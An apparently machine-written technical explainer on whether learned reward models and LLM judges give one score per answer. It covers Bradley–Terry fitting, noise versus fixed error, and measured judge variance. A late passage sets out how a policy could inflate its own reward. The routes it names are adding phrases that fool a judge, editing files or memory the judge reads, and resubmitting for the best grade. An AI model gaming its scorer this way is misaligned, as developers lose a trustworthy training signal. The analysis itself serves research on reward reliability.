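# Whether learned reward models must be single-valued functions, and what breaks when they are not

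## What a reward model does and what one value per input means

A reward model is a learned scorer for the outputs of an AI system. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Training then changes the system so that its answers earn higher scores. Developers of large language models use reward models for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. Textbooks treat r as a function, which gives each pair (x, y) exactly one score. Many current scorers can give the same pair different scores. For example, a language model that grades the same answer twice may give it an 8 and then a 2. Whether this does any harm depends on how training uses the score and why the score varies.

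### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure in its title (RLHF) into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. The language model being trained is usually called the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x.

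The preference data usually come in pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The record contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but no numerical score. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

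A language model used in place of the annotator is called an LLM judge. Lambert reproduces a judge prompt from an early chat evaluation, in which the model is instructed to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, explain itself briefly, and then pick one answer or declare a tie. Other judges give grades. For answers that a program can check, developers use a verifier, such as a suite of unit tests, which returns pass or fail. In this report, "scorer" means anything that supplies the reward.

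### The Bradley–Terry formula and its free constant

To get numbers out of pairs, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo's work of 1929 on playing strengths and to the formal version that Bradley and Terry gave in 1952. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt:

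P(y beats y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all the records. A record's loss is about 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by 3 and about 3.05 if it trails by 3. The optimiser reduces the loss by changing the network's weights to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

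Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Take any quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Then

r′(x, y) − r′(x, y′) = [r(x, y) + f(x)] − [r(x, y′) + f(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y′),

and every predicted preference stays exactly where it was. The constant can be +10 for one prompt and −4 for the next. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ in this way. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot tell equivalent functions apart, however many of them one collects, so developers settle the matter by convention, for instance by shifting the scores to average zero. It also follows that a 5 on one prompt and a 3 on another need not mean that the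 first answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, puts the limit a little more generously: score comparisons carry meaning between answers, or features of answers, that similar training comparisons connect.

The data therefore fit more than one reward function, which is different from one function giving several values for the same input. Celsius and kelvin, for example, differ by a constant, but each scale gives one reading for any given temperature. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well even in the limit of infinite data, and notes that the ambiguity is harmless whenever all the candidates lead to the same result downstream. The candidates in the paper are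 all deterministic functions. An appendix covers rewards drawn at random from a distribution, as a different and larger space of possibilities.

### One value per input

A rule is single-valued if each input has exactly one output. For a reward, this means that if a scorer gives the pair (x, y) the score r on one occasion and s on another, then r = s. Different inputs can share a score, so a verifier that gives every wrong program a 0 is still single-valued. In mathematics, a function is single-valued by definition, so the phrase "single-valued function" is strictly redundant. It is useful here because it distinguishes a function from a relation that links one answer to several scores, and from a random variable that takes a new value at each call.

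The standard reward model is single-valued by construction. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that has a single output. Liu and colleagues write the result as r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt and answer together (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and η is a list of learned weights of the same length. If the weights are fixed and the run is deterministic, the same text always produces the same φ and therefore the same score. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, would make the score vary between runs if left on. Hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order from run to run could also change the score, though usually only by a tiny amount. A second network trained on the same comparisons would produce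 different scores, but it would be a separate function, also with one value per input.

Giving each input a single score does not make the scores right. A network with one scalar output can score a long answer above a better one, and it will repeat that error every time it scores the same two answers.

### Three ways to use a score

Training a policy by reinforcement learning means, in the standard formulation that Rafailov and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both give, maximising

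E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over prompts from the dataset and answers sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and a policy that moves far enough away can get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The free constant therefore has no effect on the policy either. Adding f(x) multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled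 to sum to one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, works with scores inside a group. The policy draws several answers to one prompt, and each answer receives a group-relative advantage, which *Part I* (2025), a study of such training for reasoning models, defines as

advantage of answer i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. When all scores in a group are nearly equal, the standard deviation is close to zero, so the version in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small positive number to the denominator. The method uses the group average as the expected reward, so it doesn't need a second network to predict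 it.

Best-of-n involves no training. The model generates n answers, the scorer grades them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) applies this method to four answers, grading each one eight times with the judge and selecting the one with the highest average score.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt also has no effect on either of these, because it shifts the group mean by the same amount as the scores and doesn't change the ranking. But all three formulas take exactly one number per answer, and none specifies what to do if a second call would have returned a different one.

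### Where several scores for one answer come from

An LLM judge writes its grade as text, drawing each word fragment from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* notes that at any temperature above 0, the judge defines a distribution over scores for a given answer, and a single call returns one sample. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) treats every pair of prompt and answer as having an unknown mean score and an unknown variance, which one can only estimate by repeated calls. The spread may be small. A rubric judge in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a self-agreement rate of 0.983 on repeats. Lambert mentions temperature 0 as a common trick for reducing the variance of ratings.

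Other variation only looks random because the notation r(x, y) omits some of what the judge reads. Besides x and y, the judge reads instructions, perhaps a rubric, and perhaps a rival answer placed before or after the one under review. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which presents a system for peer review and rebuttal, found that a judge's preferences shifted with the order of the candidates as well as between repeated trials, and it kept LLM judges out of its reward for this reason. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that the layout of the judge prompt also matters, and that on some combinations of judge and model it matters more than sampling does. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) measures the two kinds of variation separately, as the variance over exact repeats and the variance over versions of the same answer that keep its meaning but change the wording, the order or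 the placement of evidence.

In principle, left-out inputs are simple to handle by adding them to the reward function as a third argument, c, and writing r(x, y, c). If the judge is deterministic once c is fixed, the score is single-valued again. Statisticians who rank sports teams have long done the equivalent by adding a home-advantage term to the Bradley–Terry formula, and Fang and colleagues list position bias in search results as a covariate of the same type. Somebody still has to choose which c to use in training.

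An ensemble scores the same answer with several reward models, such as five models from five training runs. Each model is a function that returns one score, but the answer has no single score until someone decides how to combine the five.

People are the hardest case because the Bradley–Terry formula, as given above, assumes that all annotators share one underlying reward. Liu and colleagues object that real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Some of the models they review keep one reward for everybody and multiply the score difference by a reliability parameter for each annotator, so that a careful annotator follows the shared ranking closely and a careless one chooses almost at random. These models suit annotators who agree about what is good but differ in how well they recognize it. For annotators who want different things, other models fit a separate reward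 per person or per group. Liu and colleagues think the decision about which of these rewards to estimate, or whether to estimate an average, comes before any fitting. Pairwise preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no assignment of scores reproduces them.

### Redrawn noise, fixed error and two answers

For what follows, the origin of the variation matters less than whether it repeats. Redrawn noise is random variation that the scorer draws afresh each time it scores the same answer. A fixed error is a difference between score and true quality that recurs on every call. If one supposes that an answer has a true quality q(x, y) on the judge's scale (which is itself in doubt where people's values differ), then the score on call k is

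score_k = q(x, y) + b(x, y) + ε_k,

where b is the fixed error and ε_k is the redrawn noise, with an average of zero. The mean score, meaning the average over many independent calls, is q + b. The variance of ε_k is the judge noise. Averaging nine independent calls cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a third and does nothing whatever to b. A deterministic reward model has no judge noise, and all of its error is fixed.

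The same cause can produce either noise that is redrawn at each call or an error that recurs, depending on the setup. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, shuffling the order at every call turns that preference into redrawn noise, but always putting the new answer first gives every new answer the same undeserved bonus. An ensemble produces redrawn noise when the software picks a random member at each call, while a single member used throughout training contributes its own fixed errors. A judge at temperature 0 returns the same grade each time, so any difference between that grade and the answer's quality recurs too.

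Suppose a judge grades two answers to one prompt on a ten-point scale. Answer A scores 7 on every call, while answer B scores 8 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, independently on each call. B's mean score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, below A's 7. Yet if the judge grades each answer once and the higher grade wins, B beats A in 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to a large number of these single-call comparisons would score B above A by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

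The grades do not show which answer is better. B may contain a real error that the judge catches on two calls out of five, in which case A is better, or B may be sound and the judge misreads it on two calls out of five, in which case B is better. Either case would produce a mean of 5.6 and a win rate of 60%.

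## How a random or many-valued scorer can be written as a function

A judge that gives the same answer to the same prompt an 8 on some calls and a 2 on others is not a function of the prompt and the answer. One can still rewrite it as a function by treating its randomness as an extra input, or by changing its output to a probability distribution, a set of scores, or a single summary such as the mean. Almost any scorer can be rewritten in these ways, but they differ in how much of the scorer's behaviour they preserve and in whether an optimiser can use the result.

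### Adding the random seed as an input

Software that samples text from a language model takes its random choices from a number generator, and the generator starts from a number called the seed. If the same judge grades the same answer from the same seed, it produces the same grade (hardware effects aside). Writing ξ for the seed makes r(x, y, ξ) single-valued. In the mathematics, ξ is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the two answers above, one can write

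r(x, A, ξ) = 7 for every ξ,

r(x, B, ξ) = 8 if ξ ≤ 0.6, and 2 otherwise.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use this construction for a pass/fail checker that makes mistakes. Their checker passes a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺(x), the false-positive rate, and fails a correct one with probability ρ⁻(x), the false-negative rate. With ξ independent of both prompt and answer, the score is

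for a wrong answer: 1 if ξ ≤ ρ⁺(x), and 0 otherwise,

for a correct answer: 1 if ξ ≤ 1 − ρ⁻(x), and 0 otherwise.

With a false-positive rate ρ⁺ of 0.1 and a false-negative rate ρ⁻ of 0.2, both correct and wrong answers pass at a seed of 0.05, only correct ones pass at 0.5, and none pass at 0.9. Over many seeds, wrong answers pass 10% of the time and correct ones 80%, which matches the two error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues calculate that a policy that answers correctly with probability p earns an average reward of ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p. With these numbers that is 0.1 + 0.7p, so each percentage point of real accuracy adds only 0.7 points of reward.

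The same trick works far beyond checkers. Information theorists call the general result the functional representation lemma, and probability theorists call it noise outsourcing, or transfer. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) quotes the lemma before strengthening it. For any random variables X and Y, there is a random variable Z, independent of X, such that Y is a function of X and Z. Here X is the prompt together with the answer, Y is the score, and Z is the seed. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) gives the conditions. X and Y must take values in standard Borel spaces, a technical class that includes the real numbers, finite lists of grades and the set of all text strings. The function must be measurable, which is a weak requirement, but need not be differentiable. Shen, Guo and Bach (2026) point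 out in *Generalized Engression Models* that the seed can be any real-valued noise in which no single value has positive probability, because such noise can be converted into a uniform number. They add that the resulting function can be highly discontinuous, so the lemma does not guarantee that a neural network could learn it.

For numerical scores, let F(s) be the probability that the judge gives answer y a score of s or less, and define r(x, y, ξ) as the smallest s for which F(s) ≥ ξ. Then r(x, y, ξ) ≤ s exactly when ξ ≤ F(s). If ξ is uniform, this happens with probability F(s), so the rewritten scorer has the same distribution of scores as the judge.

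For B, this recipe returns 2 for seeds up to 0.4 and 8 for larger ones, whereas the formula at the start of this section returned 8 for the low seeds. Both are correct, because both give an 8 on 60% of seeds. Li and El Gamal have another construction for scores from a list, such as grades from 1 to 10. It draws an independent random number from the exponential distribution for each grade, divides each number by the judge's probability of giving that grade, and returns the grade with the smallest result. They also show that a seed with finitely many values is enough when the inputs and outputs are finite. For two answers and ten grades, at most 2 × (10 − 1) + 2 = 20 values are needed.

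The lemma gives many functions for the same scorer, and the choice among them matters if a seed is reused. If a developer fixes ξ = 0.3 for all of training, B scores 8 on every call under one formula and 2 on every call under the other. In both cases, noise that was redrawn on each call becomes a fixed error. Sharing a seed between answers also affects how they compare. In the checker above, any seed that passes a wrong answer also passes a correct one, so a wrong answer never outscores a correct one when they share a seed. With separate seeds, it does so in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of pairs. The lemma reproduces only the distribution of each individual score. How the scores of different answers vary together is a separate property of the scorer, and independent calls need a fresh ξ for each.

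Adding a seed therefore preserves the distribution of scores for every answer, but it doesn't help an optimiser much, because the policy has no access to ξ when it writes an answer. Given only x and y, the score is as random as before. The lemma also covers nearly every scorer with a stable distribution, so calling a scorer "a function" in this sense rules out almost nothing.

### Returning a distribution or a set

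A random scorer can be written as a function of the same inputs if its output is a probability distribution over scores, p(r | x, y). Answer A then maps to a distribution with all its weight on 7, and answer B maps to one with weight 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 2. This function is single-valued because each answer has exactly one distribution.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model should have this form. It suggests either training an ensemble and treating its members' scores as a sample, or putting a Bayesian final layer on a single network, which yields a normal distribution with its own mean and variance for each answer. This distribution describes uncertainty about what the reward is, whereas the judge's describes how the grade changes from call to call. Both are written p(r | x, y), so the notation doesn't show whether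 averaging more calls would shrink the spread.

A distribution keeps details that a single number loses. Shen and colleagues point out that when a distribution has two peaks, the mean can fall between them and describe neither. This happens with B, whose mean of 5.6 is a grade the judge never gives.

Two answers often can't be ranked when their scores are distributions instead of single numbers. One answer is clearly ahead of another if it is at least as likely to reach each grade and more likely to reach some. Here A is more likely to score at least 7 (100% against 60%), but B is more likely to score at least 8 (60% against 0%), so neither is clearly ahead.

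Researchers in distributional reinforcement learning have worked with this kind of object for years, although their random quantity is usually the total reward over many steps. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argued for modelling the whole distribution of that total, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is a book on the subject. Anyone who keeps the whole distribution must still say which distributions are better. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) optimise statistical functionals, which are rules that turn a distribution into a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case of this approach.

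The function can also output a set of scores, which is coarser than a probability distribution. A maps to {7} and B to {2, 8}, or to the interval from 2 to 8 if only the range matters. This is useful when nobody can supply probabilities, for instance when a company has two rubrics and hasn't decided between them. But B's set would be the same even if the scorer returned 8 only once in a thousand calls. Sets also give a clear ranking only when their ranges don't overlap, so B can't be ranked against A, though it would rank below A if its range were 2 to 6.

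LLM judges also pose a practical problem. A language model normally assigns at least a tiny probability to every word fragment, so if the judge samples without restriction, every answer has the same set of possible grades, which is the whole scale. One could drop grades below some probability or collect the grades seen in ten calls, but the set would then depend on the cut-off or the number of calls.

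### Returning one summary

An optimiser needs a number, and a summary of the distribution provides one. Four common summaries of the two answers are:

| Summary | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 5.6 | A |
| Median | 7 | 8 | B |
| 25th percentile | 7 | 2 | A |
| Minimum | 7 | 2 | A |

Every row is an ordinary single-valued reward function that can be used in any of the training or selection formulas. The rows disagree about which answer is better, and the grades alone don't show which row is right, so choosing a summary requires guessing why the judge gave B low grades. The mean and the minimum rank the answers correctly if those grades reflect a real error, and the median does if the judge misread B.

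The mean has the advantage that a policy's expected score equals the average of its answers' mean scores, weighted by how often the policy gives each answer. Medians and minimums don't combine this way. But the mean depends on the distances between grades. If the developer relabels the judge's grade of 2 as a 6, the order of the three grades stays the same, but B's mean rises to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 and B overtakes A. The rankings in the other three rows stay the same under any relabelling that preserves the order of the grades. For a quantity with natural units, such as the number of tests passed, the distances may well mean something. This is much less obvious for a judge's ten-point scale, where the mean treats the step from 2 to 7 as worth five times the step from 7 to 8.

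The median doesn't depend on how low the bad grade is, so it would still be 8 if the judge gave B a 0 instead of a 2 on the other calls. It can also jump from 8 to 2 when the chance of an 8 slips from 0.51 to 0.49. At exactly 0.5, every number from 2 to 8 satisfies the usual definition of a median, so the median is itself many-valued unless we adopt a convention, such as taking the lowest.

Taking the minimum makes sense if one low grade is good evidence of a real fault. It is a poor choice if the judge occasionally gives a wrong grade, and if the judge can give any grade to any answer, the minimum is always the bottom of the scale. Hahami and colleagues similarly point out that choosing a rule for combining an ensemble's members means making assumptions about the shape of the reward distribution and how far to guard against its low end.

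### What reinforcement learning theory requires

Standard theory adopts the mean, and it does not require the reward itself to be constant. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, set out the framework in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent in state s takes an action a, then receives a reward and moves to a new state s′. Both the reward and the new state are random variables, with joint probability p(s′, r | s, a). The chapter describes p as "an ordinary deterministic function of four arguments", so the textbook already treats a random reward as a function into probabilities. The two-argument reward is then defined from it:

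r(s, a) = E[R | s, a] = the sum, over all possible rewards r, of r × P(r | s, a).

For a chat model that gives one answer and stops, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. So B's reward in the textbook sense is its mean score, 5.6.

One of the chapter's worked examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The number of cans it finds in a search is random, but the table that specifies the problem lists only the expected number, because that is enough to define the robot's task.

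Sutton and Barto also use the expectation to define a goal. They propose the "reward hypothesis", that goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a scalar signal. Someone who finds a grade of 2 unacceptable, however rare, might object that an average lets good grades make up for it. A supporter of the hypothesis can reply that the developer should score a 2 as −1,000 and average as before, which moves the disagreement into the choice of numbers.

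A finite problem has finitely many possible rewards, so the mean reward always exists. More general treatments have to assume it does. Published notes on the book by Bellemare and colleagues, also titled *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, list as an assumption that the reward distribution for each state and action has a finite mean, even though the theory is built to keep the whole distribution.

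Each call must return one number, the state and action must determine the distribution of that number, and the distribution must have a finite mean. A judge that grades the same answer 8 and then 2 can meet all three conditions. Showing that the average is also enough for the training gradient requires a separate argument.

### Where the rewriting stops helping

A missing mean is the rarest failure. It can occur only when scores are unbounded, so pass/fail scores and grades from 1 to 10 always have a mean. Suppose a developer rewards a program for its speed-up, computed as one second divided by the measured running time, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 second. The average speed-up is infinite because very short times contribute so much. Capping the reward at C gives a finite mean of 1 + ln C, which is about 5.6 with a cap of 100 and about 10.2 with a cap of 10,000.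 A rival program with a steady speed-up of 7 therefore ranks higher under the first cap and lower under the second. The median speed-up is 2 under either cap. Hahami and colleagues' own summary averages an exponential of the score, which requires more than a finite mean, and they recommend quantile-based summaries when the distribution has heavy tails.

Drift is more common. The lemma produces a function for a single joint distribution of inputs and scores. If the developer swaps the judge for a newer model halfway through training, or edits its rubric, the distribution changes and so does the function. If the new judge gives B an 8 on 90% of calls instead of 60%, B's mean rises from 5.6 to 7.4, which puts it above A. Pooling equal numbers of grades from before and after the change gives B a mean of 6.5, which matches neither judge and still ranks B below A.

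The textbook remedy is to add the missing information to the state. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the requirement that the current state and action determine the probabilities is best seen as a restriction on the state, which must include everything in the past that affects the future. The judge's version can be added as an argument of r, like the other omitted inputs, and as with them, we must choose which value to train on.

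The most serious problem arises when the policy affects how the scorer behaves. El Mansouri and colleagues assume that the checker's error rates depend only on the prompt. Under that assumption, a correct answer has a higher mean score than a wrong one whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1. But in their introduction they also mention LLM judges that accept wrong solutions because of a persuasive phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step." Suppose adding such a phrase raises a wrong answer's chance of passing from 0.1 to 0.9. Its mean score is then higher than the 0.8 of a correct answer without the phrase, so training will favour it.

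In a sense, the score is still a function r(x, y, ξ), because the phrase is part of y. The seed ξ is still independent, and the mean is still finite. But the errors can no longer be assumed to be unrelated to the answer's wording. Averaging over ξ does not remove this error, because it is part of the mean.

The function of x and y fails when the policy can affect the score through something other than the answer. An agent might edit a file that the judge reads, leave text in a memory that the judge carries over to later calls, or be allowed to resubmit. If it can submit the same text B up to five times and keep the best grade, it gets an 8 with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, and B's mean rises from 5.6 to about 7.9. Sutton and Barto exclude such cases by drawing the boundary between agent and environment so that the computation of reward is external to the agent, which cannot change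 it arbitrarily.

If that boundary fails, each policy π has its own mean score, r_π(x, y). The lemma still applies to any one policy, but the mean score function now changes with the policy, and a training method that assumes it is fixed will leave out the policy's effect on its own grades. This can happen without any manipulation. For example, if a judge grades each answer against a rival answer drawn from the current policy, the same answer will get a different average grade as the rivals improve.

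## How much scorers vary when they see the same answer twice

When a scorer grades the same answer repeatedly, how far a single score can fall from the mean depends mostly on whether the scorer writes its grade as text. A reward model that outputs a single number normally returns almost the same one every time. An LLM judge, which writes its grade as text, may give exactly the same grade each time or grades that span most of its scale, and researchers have measured both.

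### Reward models with one numerical output

Dropout can change such a score a lot, though it is easy to turn off. While it is on, the software sets each number in a layer to zero with probability p and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p, which keeps the layer's average output the same. Suppose dropout applies only to the final representation φ(x, y), which the reward model multiplies by its weights η to get the score. The variance of the score over repeated runs is then

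p/(1 − p) × the sum of all the squared terms (η_i φ_i)².

Suppose the dropout probability is p = 0.1 and the score is a sum of 4,096 terms of mixed sign, each of size 0.05. The squares of the terms add up to 10.24, which gives the score a variance of 1.14 and a standard deviation of about 1.07. If two answers get independent noise of this size, an answer that truly leads by one point will score lower about a quarter of the time. Setting the network to evaluation mode turns off dropout, which removes this noise.

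The order of arithmetic has a much smaller effect but is harder to control. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. Hardware usually keeps running totals in a more precise format, so the discrepancy is far smaller than in this example.

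Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the batch size, the number of texts processed together. A reward model on a busy server may therefore score the same answer slightly differently depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) guard against a related problem in *Thomson*, a technical report on a language model from Thomson Reuters. During training, they record the probability of each word fragment when the model generates it, partly because recomputing it later with different software can give a different value.

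In a scalar reward model, a tiny rounding difference usually stays tiny and matters only for near-ties. In an LLM judge, it can change the final grade by whole points. A judge at temperature 0 always picks the most probable next fragment, but if two fragments are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one it picks. The rest of the judge's text, including the grade, depends on that choice.

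### Sixteen grades for each answer

In *ODRPO*, a paper proposing a training method for noisy grades, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) tested how closely a model's repeated grades of the same answer agree. They had the small open model Qwen2.5-7B write eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad dataset of user instructions. A larger open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then graded each answer 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10 at temperature 1, producing 128,000 grades in total.

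To find out whether the 16 calls ranked the eight answers in the same order, they used Kendall's W. This statistic treats each call as a separate judge and converts its grades into ranks. For m calls and n answers without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

An answer's total is the sum of its ranks over all the calls, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if every call produces the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

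Suppose three calls rank three answers. Two give the order A, B, C, and the third gives B, A, C. The rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, with an average of 6, so S = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. Full agreement would give totals of 3, 6 and 9 and S = 18. W is therefore 14/18, or about 0.78.

The median W over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614. With 16 calls, this corresponds to an average rank correlation between two calls of about 0.59, by the formula (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of calls. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9.

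They also report that the standard deviation of the 16 grades reached about 4.5 for some answers. That is close to the maximum the scale allows, which a judge would reach by giving a 1 on half of its calls and a 10 on the other half.

A low W can mean that judge noise is large or that the answers are too similar to rank. If two answers have mean scores of 7.1 and 7.2, even slight noise will keep reversing their order. Both causes may contribute here, since all eight answers came from the same model, and Patel and colleagues observe that mean grades varied more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt. The result is good evidence that a single call ranks these answers unreliably, but it doesn't measure the judge's noise in points.

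### Exact repeats and harmless rewording

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* measures how many points a judge's score varies by when it scores the same answer again, and compares this with the effect of wording. Its 60 test answers are travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people, at three levels of quality. For each plan, the researchers generated 55 reworded or reordered versions with the same content. They also had each judge score the original plan five times. All three judges ran at temperature 0.

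Averaged over the judges, the variances for the medium- and high-quality plans were as follows. The last column is the second minus the first.

| Travellers | Exact repeats | Reworded versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.68 |

The paper emphasises that, for groups of eight travellers, rewording produced 2.6 times as much variance as exact repetition. But each reworded version was scored in a separate call to the judge, so the scores also contain judge noise. If the two effects are independent, the last column better estimates the variance that wording adds, which is 0.68 for groups of eight, or about 1.6 times the repeat variance.

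The three judges, all run at a temperature of 0, differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Gemini-3-Flash had a repeat variance of 0.00 for every group size and quality level, while its variance over rewordings ranged from 0.12 to 1.72. Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave different scores when the same input was repeated. DeepSeek's repeat variance reached 1.77 and exceeded its variance over rewordings in three of its twelve combinations of group size and quality.

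All of Gemini's rewording variance is therefore fixed error in the sense used earlier. In one example, the researchers moved the traveller who wanted popular photo spots from last to first in the discussion, and Gemini's score rose from 3.5 to 5.5 even though the plan was the same. Repeated calls would have returned the same two scores. A policy can learn to write in the order that gets the higher score.

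Breaking a grade into smaller decisions made it less sensitive to wording in some cases but not in others. With Gemini and groups of eight, scoring on fixed dimensions with fixed weights cut the variance over rewordings from 1.57 to 0.82, but for groups of two it raised the variance from 0.45 to 0.70. A checklist of yes-or-no items did worse than direct scoring for groups of eight, with a variance of 2.22.

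### Ranking the answers together

When a judge grades answers one at a time, it may be strict on one call and lenient on the next. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, a paper on training models to reason about images, tried to avoid this by having the judge rank all the correct answers to a prompt in one call. They compared this with separate grading on 500 prompts with eight answers each, using gpt-oss-20b at temperature 0.7 as the judge for both methods and repeating the scoring four times. The average variance of an answer's reward was 0.026 with separate grading and 0.016 with ranking.

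The comparison favours joint ranking, but the two rewards are on different scales. Separate grades run from 0 to 1. The joint method gives each answer a point for every correct answer ranked below it and half a point for every tie, divides by the number of rivals, and subtracts the group average, so its rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5. An answer's ranking reward is 0 on every repeat if it is the only correct answer or if the judge always declares a tie. Such prompts can lower the average variance even if the judge is no more consistent.

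A smaller variance also doesn't necessarily make a reward more useful. Multiplying all the separate grades by 0.78 would cut their variance by about as much as joint ranking did, but would leave every ranking exactly as noisy as before. Showing that joint ranking gives a clearer signal would also require comparing how far apart the answers' mean rewards are. Jia and colleagues report better results after training with joint ranking, but their repeat test includes neither this comparison nor the scalar reward model they trained with.

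### Why other judges look stable

Several studies report that their judges' scores hardly change when the grading is repeated. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models notice unsafe intentions in conversations about images, used GPT-5-mini to grade safety and helpfulness from 1 to 5. The tested models' average scores barely changed across three grading runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o Mini as the judge and repeated each judge-based measure ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

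Much of the apparent conflict with *ODRPO* comes from averaging, because a model's average score can be stable even when the grades for single answers are very unstable. If each grade has independent noise with standard deviation s, the average of N grades has noise with standard deviation s/√N. MTMCS-Bench contains 12,032 dialogues, half safe and half unsafe. Even if each grade had a standard deviation of a full point, the average of 6,000 grades would have a standard deviation of about 0.013.

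*RubricAtlas* (2026), which grades research reports written by AI agents, estimates that the standard deviation from run to run is 4.1 points for one report and 0.42 points for an average over 98 tasks. Dividing 4.1 by √98 gives 0.41, so averaging accounts for almost all of the difference. The estimates include some variation caused by wording, because the repeat run used a shorter version of part of the instructions.

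The same pattern appears in *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. A GPT-5.4 judge scored 10,000 slides in three runs, and the average standard deviation for a single task was between 3.0 and 3.8 points. For GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex, the average score of a specialised workflow beat that of a direct one by 3.16, 3.32 and 3.61 points in the three runs. The lead was nearly the same each time, although it was about as large as the noise in a single score.

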